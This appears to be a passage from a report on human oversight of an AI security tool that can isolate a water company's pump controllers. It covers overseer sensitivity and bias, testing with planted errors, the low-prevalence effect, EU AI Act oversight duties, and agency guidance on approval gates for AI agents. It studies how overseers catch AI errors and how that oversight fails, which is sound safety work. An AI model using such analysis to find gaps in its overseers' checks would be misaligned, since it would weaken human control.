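A hit is an AI error that the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate here is the share of sound outputs that the overseer objects to, not the rate of the tool's own false alarms. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. An overseer with a d′ of 0 is as likely to object to a sound output as to an error. A positive c means that the overseer is reluctant to object, and a negative c means that the overseer is inclined to object.

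At the water company, an AI error is a proposal to isolate controllers because of a harmless session, and a sound output is a proposal prompted by a real intruder. Suppose the company tests an operator on recorded alerts before it deploys the tool and again a year later:

| | Before deployment | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 85% | 55% |
| Sound proposals wrongly rejected | 20% | 5% |
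| d′ | 1.04 + 0.84 ≈ 1.9 | 0.13 + 1.64 ≈ 1.8 |
| c | −½ (1.04 − 0.84) ≈ −0.1 | −½ (0.13 − 1.64) ≈ 0.8 |

The catch rate has dropped by 30 points, yet the operator can tell good proposals from bad almost as well as before, but now objects less readily. A course on reading session logs would probably do little good, so the company should find out why the operator now approves so much. Perhaps a manager reprimanded someone for dismissing a real attack, or the queue has grown and approving is quicker. If the operator had caught 55% of errors while still wrongly rejecting 20% of sound proposals, d′ would have fallen to about 1.0, and training or better records would be the right remedy.

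The new threshold is not necessarily worse. In an average month, with about 50 false alerts and 1.9 real ones, the operator used to approve 7.5 needless isolations and dismiss 0.38 real attacks. Now the operator approves 22.5 needless isolations and dismisses about 0.1 attacks. Using the earlier figure of €2 million for an unstopped attack, and assuming that the operator always decides before the harm is done, the monthly cost is:

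| Cost of a needless isolation | Before deployment | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | €910,000 | €640,000 |
| €200,000 | €2.3 million | €4.7 million |

The operator has become better at protecting the cheap pump and much worse at protecting the expensive one. The theory also gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(sound proposals / wrong proposals) × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a missed error)]

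With a d′ of 1.8, this comes to about 0.75 for the €20,000 pump and about −0.5 for the €200,000 pump. A company could use such targets to tell operators which of the tool's decisions to accept when they are unsure. The targets are rough because the formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and real data may not.

### How many planted errors are enough

A small test can't show that an operator rarely misses errors. An operator who misses one error in ten still has a 4% chance of catching all 30 planted errors in a test, because 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. A perfect score on that test therefore rules out only miss rates above about 10%, with 95% confidence. For any perfect score, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted errors, so the company would need about 300 catches in a row to show that the operator misses no more than 1%.

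Small tests also make changes hard to detect. If each of the water company's two tests had used 20 wrong proposals and 20 sound ones, the 30-point fall in errors caught would have had a margin of error of about 27 points. The margin for the 15-point fall in wrong rejections would have been about 20 points, so that fall could easily have been chance. The company would know that the operator was catching fewer errors, but not whether the cause was a loss of skill or a change of threshold. With 100 proposals of each kind, the margins would shrink to about 12 and 9 points.

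### Planted threats at airports

Airports have planted test items in live work for longer and on a larger scale than anyone overseeing AI has. Many use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about factory inspectors and people who monitor radar.

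Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system put an image into 2.9% of bags. To find out how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one, the researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. Reliability reached 0.7 at about 100 images per screener. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, but decisions that affect a person, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8.

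Reliability grows with the length of a test according to the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, the new reliability is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, 200 would give about 0.82. The formula that predicts this fitted the airport's data well, but the number of images needed grew over the years. By the last six months, a screener needed 189 images for a reliability of 0.7 and 728 for 0.9, and nobody had seen that many. The average score had climbed to around 90%, which left little room for differences between screeners. The screeners may have improved or come to know the images.

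To check whether screeners who find planted threats also find real ones, Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items, and the odds of finding one rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on planted images. But screeners scored higher on planted images than in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of planted threats will probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

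Planted images can be easier to spot than real threats because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws are practising the wrong skill, and they have a reason to do so because a low score can lead to retraining under EU rules.

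The airport's system recorded hits and misses but no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of liquid. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c). A screener with a high hit rate may be good at spotting threats or may simply stop a lot of bags. A company that tests its overseers with planted AI errors, but not with outputs known to be sound, will have the same problem.

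### People miss what they rarely see

Planted threats also make threats less rare, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

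Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. Newly trained airport screeners were better at finding weapons in a set of bags that contained many, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. People miss extremely rare targets most often. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

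*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (c rose), but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in c, which suggests that journals favoured striking results and that the true shift is smaller than the average reported, though this bias would have to be very large to explain the whole shift.

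Operators may make some of these misses by responding too quickly and giving an answer they didn't intend. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people who seldom see a target get into a rhythm of quickly answering "no", and that misses fall sharply when they can correct an answer. The water company could cheaply let operators take back a dismissal, though this would not help an operator who never opened the log.

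Which cases are rare depends on the tool. If an AI is right 97% of the time, its errors are rare and overseers will tend to let them through. At the water company, real attacks are rare, about 4 in 100 alerts, so the effect would push the operator towards dismissing them. Something else must explain why an operator drifts towards approving everything, as in the worked example.

The effect also undermines many tests. If half the alerts in a test are real attacks, operators will expect attacks and dismiss fewer of them than they do on a normal night. Comparisons over time are valid only if the share of real attacks stays the same from test to test. If the company had used one share before deployment and another a year later, that change alone might have shifted the operator's threshold for treating an alert as an attack.

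### Whether planting errors improves oversight

Planted items may improve performance as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters and added trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, the same letter was the target in 80% of the added trials. Students' success at finding that letter in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that students had started looking for shapes like those they had seen most often.

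A water company that planted only logins with stolen passwords might therefore train its operators to notice little else. Becker and colleagues caution that letters are far simpler than real threats, and that varied examples of a broad category such as "weapons" might help people notice the whole category. Planting a wide range of attacks is sensible, though nobody has shown that it works for security alerts.

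Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did no better than having two people examine every scan. For the hospital's pump, a second operator may be more useful than a planted alert.

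Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made the low-prevalence effect stronger, probably because most of the messages confirmed that there was nothing to find. Telling the night operator that each dismissed alert was correctly dismissed could have the same effect. Becker and colleagues still recommend immediate feedback on planted items, especially missed ones, since an operator who never learns of a missed attack has no reason to expect another.

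### Planting errors in a working plant

Airports can plant images with little disruption because a screener sees many bags, and a wrong answer on a planted image means only another look at a bag. The water company has neither advantage. If 2.9% of its 52 monthly alerts were planted, an operator who worked a quarter of the shifts would see one about every 80 days. Seeing 30 would take more than six years, and seeing the 100 that Buser and colleagues recommend would take 22. The operator with 30 sites would see 30 in less than three months. For a single site, the company could not rank individuals fairly, so it should pool the results of all its operators and use them to judge the screen, the staffing and the procedure.

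Approving a planted proposal must not cut off a real pump. To prevent this, the company would need software that intercepts the command, but a fault in that software could isolate the pump anyway or block a genuine isolation command later. A routine network scan has set off a robotic arm in a plant, so engineers should review a test as carefully as any other change to the controls.

Planted alerts also take operators' time away from real ones. For an operator who gets 4 alerts an hour, 2.9% more alerts would raise the mean time to finish one, including the wait in the queue, from 60 minutes to about 68. Suspending tests when the queue is long avoids this delay, but then the company doesn't learn how its operators perform under pressure.

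Other people may respond to a planted alert as if it were real, much as police did to the cancelled alarm at Kenwood High School. Someone outside the shift should hold a list of planted alerts and be able to withdraw them from every phone and screen at once. An intruder who obtained the list could time an attack to look like a test. Operators may also start to treat real alerts as tests. Buser and colleagues mention a related risk at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it did not insert a test threat.

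Most testing can therefore take place away from the live system. Each operator could work through 50 wrong and 50 sound proposals a year on a copy of the control-room screen, using recorded alerts. At 12 minutes each, this would take 20 hours per operator. It would give the company both rates it needs to calculate d′ and c. Water companies could also use researchers' methods, such as the reversed verdicts in Bono's phishing trial, without putting a pump at risk. A draft European standard also has a clause on testing for automation bias. However, people who know they are being tested usually try harder, so the scores will probably be better than the operators' performance at night. The time of the test also matters, because a night operator may be eight hours into a shift. The EU lets airport screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, according to *Measuring and Maintaining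 Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

A few covert drills can show how large the difference is. Twice a year, a tester with permission from senior managers could log in remotely at 02:10 with an engineer's account and touch only a tank-filling pump, while a second engineer stands beside the pump. This would test the detector, the operator, the phone numbers and the manual controls together, which no set of recorded alerts can do. Two drills a year are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but they are enough to discover that the engineer's phone number is out of date or that nobody on the night shift has a key to the pumping station.

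## What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, these will include some systems that protect power grids, water works, roads and data centres. Most intrusion detectors will probably be excluded, because EU law distinguishes AI that serves only cybersecurity from AI that directly protects people and equipment. The water company's tool is hard to classify because it looks for intruders but can also cut off a pump.

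The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. Here the provider is the tool's vendor and the deployer is the water company. Article 14 requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 sets the company's duties when using it. The next two parts assume that the tool counts as high-risk.

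### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability | At the water company |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Know that about 96 of every 100 alerts are false and that the tool misses one hostile session in 20 |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember at 02:10 that the proposal may be wrong |
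| Interpret the output correctly | Recognise that "no related activity found" may mean that a search failed |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Leave the controllers connected, block the session instead, or reconnect the controllers |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Halt the tool after it has isolated 4 of 30 sites |

The vendor cannot explain the tool's limits on its own. It may know the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, but the share of alerts that are real also depends on how many of the water company's sessions are hostile. The two companies would have to work out that share together and update it during an attack campaign.

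The European Commission's *Article 14* describes automation bias as "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, especially when the system makes recommendations. The trial with AI-trained physicians suggested that awareness of this bias is weak protection against it. The Act has no matching clause on unjustified distrust, although an operator with a single site is more likely to dismiss a real alert after dozens of false ones. The duty to enable correct interpretation of the output may cover some of this distrust.

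Overseers must be able to reject the output "in any particular situation". A company rule that lets operators veto the isolation of a cheap pump only after a confirmed call to the engineer could conflict with this requirement. The rule is probably lawful, because Article 14 requires the abilities it lists only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but no court has decided the point. Overseers must also be able to reverse an output, and a vendor would struggle to show that a tool meets this requirement if it can cut a remote station's only connection.

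Article 14 also requires a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". "System" here means the AI, not the pump, so a tool that halted with four sites still cut off might comply.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action in advance, so a tool that isolates controllers by itself while an operator watches could comply. The article also sets no reaction time and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this gap and notes that standards for testing compliance are still under development. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, but it has no such rule for cutting off a hospital's water.

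### What the water company must do

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendment left the wording of this requirement unchanged.

The list resembles Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. Competence and training help give an overseer epistemic access, and authority is part of causal power. Support could include enough colleagues to keep the overseer awake and attentive. The article does not mention good intentions, so a company could meet its literal terms while reprimanding operators for every false alarm. It does not mention time either, so the operator with 30 sites might be competent, trained and fully authorised and still reach the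 last alert at 08:10. A regulator who wanted to act against understaffing would probably have to argue that such an operator lacks the necessary support.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The chart shows who has the job, but companies would have much better evidence that the person can do it if they kept test results on recorded alerts, the times of past interventions and a written statement of what the operator may do without a manager.

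Article 26 also requires the company to follow the vendor's instructions for use, so if those instructions include checking the session log, the check would be legally required. The company must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. At the water company, six months of logs would cover about 310 alerts, of which roughly 11 would be real. That is enough to study how operators handle false alarms but provides little evidence about how they handle attacks.

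The company must also monitor the system and report serious incidents. If using the system may endanger health or safety, the company must inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains. Suspending only the isolations while detection keeps running seems the sensible way to comply, although the duty refers to use of the system, not to individual functions.

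### When the rules apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

| Kind of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
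| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Because of the delay, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind the vendor or the water company as of December 2026. The substance of the oversight duties has not changed.

A stand-alone system that is on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 stays exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the individual copy. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of the tool in November 2027, the water company can buy an identical one in 2029 and neither has to comply with those rules. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, which may matter to towns that run their own water supply.

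The exemption could last for many years if a system stays unchanged, but it may end sooner for AI security tools, because vendors revise them to keep up with attackers. Replacing the underlying model could well be a significant change, while a routine update to the detection rules probably would not be. The exemption might also make a vendor hesitate to redesign the tool's screen to show operators more evidence, if the redesign would bring the whole system under the Act.

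Providers and deployers of AI in every risk class must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account what those people know and how they will use the system. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the 2026 amendment weakened this duty, and they no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The water company must still do something to teach its operators about the tool, but a short course might be enough.

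### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

The best guide to the boundary is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and its *Critical Infrastructure* page still referred to a draft in September. In *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte found no formal timetable for adoption but expects authorities to follow the guidelines closely.

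Under the draft, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

- Its provider intends it to be a safety component, which means that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents or limits harm to people or property.
- It helps to manage or run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or an electricity, gas, heating or water supply.
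- Its user is a critical entity, an organisation that a member state has designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

The Commission illustrates the boundary with examples:

| System | High-risk in the draft |
|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control that protect the perimeter of an electricity site | Yes |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability, load or shutdowns | Yes |
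| A pressure sensor in a water network | Yes |
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of a power grid's communication networks | No |
| Outage prediction that warns a grid control centre | No |
| A patrol robot in a heating plant that can only detect problems | No |

These examples are hard to reconcile. Anomaly detection for power grids is also listed as not high-risk when a human operator checks the anomalies. But an operator who checks an anomaly is often deciding whether to act on it, and the high-risk version supports that same decision. The patrol robot falls outside the rules because it only detects, yet the Commission lists detecting dangerous situations as a safety function.

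The draft also states that human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk, so a company cannot escape the rules by adding an operator who approves everything. This is sound, because otherwise the weakest form of oversight would remove the duty to provide a better one. However, the Commission excludes outage prediction from the high-risk category partly because the system leaves action to the control centre. Its other reason, that the prediction is only one of several precautions and the grid can operate safely without it, is more convincing. Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

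McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same tool can be high-risk at one water company and not at another, because it is high-risk only if the operator is a critical entity. This is awkward for vendors, who must classify a system before selling it but may not know which customers are critical entities, because operators need not disclose their status. The Commission says vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and customers can demand this in their contracts. A small waterworks is less likely to be a critical entity, although an intruder could still burst its pipes.

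The list omits some infrastructure. It does not include oil pipelines, so the rules would not cover a fuel pipeline like the one Colonial shut down in 2021. It also excludes AI safety components for nuclear energy production, although those in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could be covered. Road traffic is the only form of transport on the list. AI in trains and aircraft can be high-risk through product-safety law, but Article 14 does not apply to it directly. The EU is to write matching requirements into the separate laws for those products.

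### A tool that can stop a pump

Suppose a member state has designated the water company as a critical entity. The classification of its tool then depends on whether the tool is a safety component or only a cybersecurity component. The preamble to the AI Act excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes", and the draft guidelines apply that exclusion to critical infrastructure. Small changes to the tool could alter the result:

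| What the tool does | Probable result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Warns staff about suspicious remote sessions | Not high-risk |
| Proposes isolating pump controllers and waits for approval | Probably not high-risk |
| Isolates pump controllers by itself | Uncertain |
| Also reads tank levels and water pressure, and puts each pump into a safe state | Probably high-risk |

A tool that only warns staff is close to the Commission's example of cybersecurity monitoring for a power grid. That system monitors network traffic, alerts security staff and runs independently of the operational technology (OT) that controls the grid. The water company's tool is no longer independent of the OT once it can disconnect controllers.

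The argument for excluding the security tool is that its purpose is to stop intruders. The draft also excludes a decoy system that neutralises cyber threats in real time, so acting on a threat does not by itself make a security tool a safety component. Components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, such as intruders, are excluded too. But the same reasoning would exclude perimeter cameras, which the Commission lists as high-risk, even though physical and cyber intruders may target the same equipment.

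The argument for including the tool is that its failure could endanger people or property. The amended Act defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A needless isolation that cuts a hospital's water pressure seems to fit that description. The European Commission accepts this argument in the part of the draft on regulated products, where it says that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people, and that false positives count as failures. It treats software that controls lift doors the same way, because a malfunction could injure someone even if the software's purpose is only efficiency. In a footnote, the Commission explains that the cybersecurity exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure.

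Under the draft's wording, a tool that its vendor sells only to stop intruders would probably be excluded, even if it isolated controllers by itself. The Court of Justice could decide differently, however, because the exclusion is in the Act's preamble, which helps to interpret the Act but is not binding, and the binding definition contains no exception for cybersecurity.

According to the European Commission, authorities would judge the tool's intended purpose from the vendor's instructions, technical documentation and advertising. Promising to "prevent floods and protect drinking water" would weaken the vendor's claim that the tool is solely for cybersecurity, and a disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the rest of the material promoted high-risk uses. The vendor also could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the tool into parts. If one AI component detects an intruder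 and another adjusts the pumps in response, the Commission would assess the combination as one system.

The water company could change a system's classification by changing what the system is used for. For example, it might buy a tool that only raises warnings, then connect it to the pumps so that the tool can put them into a safe state during an attack. If this new purpose makes the system high-risk, the company takes on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's, and must meet the design requirements of Article 14 for a system that somebody else built.

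### Whether the exclusion makes sense

The Commission justifies the exclusion by saying that a cybersecurity system without a direct safety role does not protect the physical infrastructure itself. This is reasonable for a tool that only reads network traffic. A false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, and a missed attack causes physical harm only if the intruder goes on to do damage and other protections fail. The exclusion also lets defenders change their tools quickly when attackers change their methods, an advantage the draft does not mention. If a vendor had to reassess a high-risk system after every major change, its customers might be left with an old detector during a campaign like that of July 2026.

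The main objection to the exclusion for cybersecurity tools is that containment can stop a physical process, such as a pump, and the physical effect is the same whatever the software's purpose. The objection is weak for tools that only raise alerts but strong for tools that can disconnect controllers. For tools that can disconnect controllers, the exclusion removes the Article 14 duties where a mistake by an operator or a model could cut off service to a town.

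The exclusion could also discourage safer designs. A tool that cuts connections without checking the water supply looks like pure cybersecurity. One that checks whether the tank is full before isolating its pump takes physical harm into account, so a regulator might treat it as a safety component, which would give the more careful tool more legal duties. A test based on what a tool can do to equipment would avoid this problem and leave ordinary network monitoring outside the rules. It would need a clear threshold, because almost any security tool can disrupt something if staff connect it to enough equipment.

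Until the law is clearer, the water company could require the vendor to meet Article 14 by contract. The draft notes that companies may buy systems that meet the high-risk requirements for security or liability reasons, whatever their legal status. This would be worth the expense for the isolation function but harder to justify for a tool that only sorts alerts.

### NIS2 and other EU law

The main EU law on the cybersecurity of infrastructure operators is NIS2, a 2022 directive that member states put into effect through national law. It places duties on the company rather than the tool, so they apply even when an AI tool falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. NIS2 covers medium-sized and large suppliers of drinking water, as well as critical entities of any size.

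NIS2 requires appropriate and proportionate measures against cyber risks, including plans for handling incidents and keeping services running. A company that lets an AI isolate pumps would therefore find it hard to justify having no way to run them by hand. NIS2 also requires procedures for assessing whether security measures work. A company that relies on an operator to stop mistaken isolations could reasonably treat that operator as one of the measures to assess, although the directive does not mention testing overseers with planted errors or measuring how many errors they catch.

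The provision on management may be the most important for oversight. A company's management body must approve its cybersecurity measures and supervise how staff carry them out, and its members can be liable for breaches. This puts some responsibility on the people who choose the tool and the staffing, and makes it harder to blame only the night operator.

Companies must also report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. An incident does not have to be an attack. If the tool mistakenly isolated 30 sites and customers lost their water, the company might have to report that its own tool caused the outage.

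NIS2, however, has no counterpart to Article 14. It does not require that an operator be able to understand an AI's limits, reverse its actions or halt it in a safe state. A company could in principle satisfy NIS2's general terms with a fully automatic tool, if it could show that the tool was a proportionate way to manage the risk.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, covers the security of products with digital elements, including software. It can help prevent an attacker from taking over the tool, but it does not address whether the operator can recognise a bad proposal. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its official declaration of conformity covers them. The system must still meet the AI Act's separate requirement for human oversight.

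### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 leaves a vendor to work out what "appropriate and proportionate" oversight means in practice. European standards bodies are drafting more detailed requirements in prEN 18229-3. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

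The German standards body published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the draft addresses several matters on which Article 14 is silent or brief:

| Topic in the draft | The matching problem at the water company |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | The operator needs 12 minutes to review an alert |
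| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | An intruder may do harm within seconds |
| Overload and conflict | Thirty sites may raise alerts at once, or a manager may give a contrary order |
| Testing for automation bias | The operator may approve proposals without opening the log |
| Disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition | The operator may need to do more than approve or reject |

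The clause on infeasible intervention suggests that the drafters expect some systems to act too fast for a person to step in. The contents also list three kinds of oversight measure: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. Review after the event cannot prevent a pump from failing, so it matters a great deal when the standard allows a vendor to rely on it. The headings do not specify this, and they give no maximum reaction time, method for testing automation bias or pass mark.

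Another part of the draft covers measures that a vendor leaves to its customer, including limits on the remaining risk. This could be important to the water company because a vendor might otherwise deliver a tool with a poor screen and write in the manual that the customer must provide an alert and well-trained operator.

Following a standard is voluntary, but systems that conform to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development. Conforming to the draft standard on oversight therefore brings no such presumption yet.

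The water company can still use the draft's headings when it chooses a tool. It could ask the vendor how much time an operator will have, what the tool does when 30 alerts arrive together, and how the vendor tested for automation bias. It could also ask for a demonstration in which an operator isolates a test controller, reverses the isolation and halts the tool while the pump stays in a safe state.

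## What the United States and other countries expect

Outside the EU, few governments legally require a person to oversee the AI that protects infrastructure. Most of what they have published is voluntary guidance, and the most detailed comes from cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and allied countries.

### The joint guidance on AI in OT

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They advise companies to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. They also write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it can invent plausible but false information.

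The agencies distinguish passive systems from active ones. A passive system only makes recommendations, which a company can put through its usual process for approving changes. An active system influences the equipment directly, and its mistakes can escalate before operators notice them. For active systems, the agencies suggest adding points at which a person steps in, such as when the level in a tank falls below a safety limit of half full.

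Companies should also set thresholds for going back to a system without AI. The water company could withdraw the tool's power to isolate pumps after any month with 75 or more false alerts. It normally gets about 50, and chance would usually move that number by only about 7, so 75 would clearly show that something had changed. A similar threshold for missed attacks would work badly. If the tool began to miss half of all hostile sessions, real alerts would fall from about two a month to one, which could easily happen by chance. The company would need to test the tool on recorded attacks to notice the change.

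An operator that switches off the AI also needs a fallback. Staff do not have time to review every remote session themselves. A simple rule that blocks any remote session missing from the maintenance schedule would be more realistic, although it would also block engineers who need to connect in an emergency.

CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, so that they don't come to depend on the AI. The Patriot crews lacked such independent evidence. These checks suit an AI that predicts when a generator will fail, which is the agencies' main worked example. They help less at 02:10, because a technician who listens to a pump can tell that it is running badly but not whether the person logged in to its controller is an intruder.

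Some of the less prominent advice fits the water company better. Companies should know how an AI's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, the calculation that showed only 3.7% of the tool's alerts were real. Logs should distinguish the AI from human users and other machines, so an investigator can tell whether the tool or the operator cut off a pump. Vendors should disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and contracts should let customers switch off AI features.

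### Response times and automatic actions

The agencies do not state how fast a person must respond. They acknowledge that timing requirements vary greatly between sectors, and a single limit would make little sense for both a storage tank and a power line. But they could have asked each company to work out its own limit and check that its staff can meet it. A company could follow the current advice and still have one operator for 30 sites who reaches the last alert six hours late.

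The guidance describes delay mainly as a weakness of the AI, which may be too slow for industrial control. The agencies give such delays as one reason to keep a human in the loop. That makes sense if the person can act through a faster or more reliable channel, but at the water company the person adds 12 minutes.

The guidance also leaves open which security actions may be automatic. Its overview of AI uses lists "autonomous defense" for office and industrial systems as an example of AI that runs on business networks, but does not specify what such a defence may do on its own. Its advice on human involvement concerns AI that helps to run a plant, but a security tool can also stop the control room from operating a pump by cutting the connection to the pump's controller.

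The warning about language models has a similar gap. In the guidance, "safety" always means physical safety, which the agencies define separately from cybersecurity. Deciding whether a login is hostile is a security decision, so the warning does not obviously apply. Deciding to isolate the hospital's pump is both a security decision and a safety decision. The agencies are concerned about false information that leads to physical harm, so a company should probably apply the warning to any isolation that could cause such harm, whatever the tool's purpose.

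The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the OT network to the AI and give the AI no lasting connection back in, which would indirectly limit automatic action. A tool built this way could still detect the 02:10 session, but it could not send commands to the controllers. It would have to prompt a person to act, or control a separate device at the edge of the network that could cut the connection. The design would protect the pumps if an attacker took over the tool. However, the edge device might only be able to cut off a whole station, not a single controller.

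The document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law, according to its disclaimer. A court or regulator might still treat it as evidence of what a careful company would do, particularly after an accident that following the advice could have prevented.

### The guidance on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human intervention. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) gives the publication date as 1 May and describes the subject as agents in IT environments. The publication is therefore not mainly about physical equipment such as pumps, but it does address operators of critical infrastructure.

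Their advice on approval is more definite than the OT guidance:

- An agent should not carry out a high-impact action until a person has approved it.
- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent.
- People should be able to interrupt an agent during a task and reverse its actions afterwards.
- An agent that is uncertain should stop and refer the matter to a person.
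- A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it.

The agencies leave each company to define "high-impact" by assessing the likelihood, impact and reversibility of each action, much as Zeltser does in his matrix. Their examples of actions that may need approval include resetting systems and deleting critical records. Isolating a pump would surely count as high-impact if it could cut off supply to a hospital, but ending one remote session might not.

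The agencies' default, that an uncertain agent should stop, works well when doing nothing is harmless. At 02:10, however, a tool that kept waiting would leave a possible intruder connected to the pumps. On the earlier figures, if nobody answers, the tool should isolate any pump for which a needless isolation costs less than about €54,000. The company can reconcile this with the default by approving the isolation in advance, so that the tool is following a human decision when it acts.

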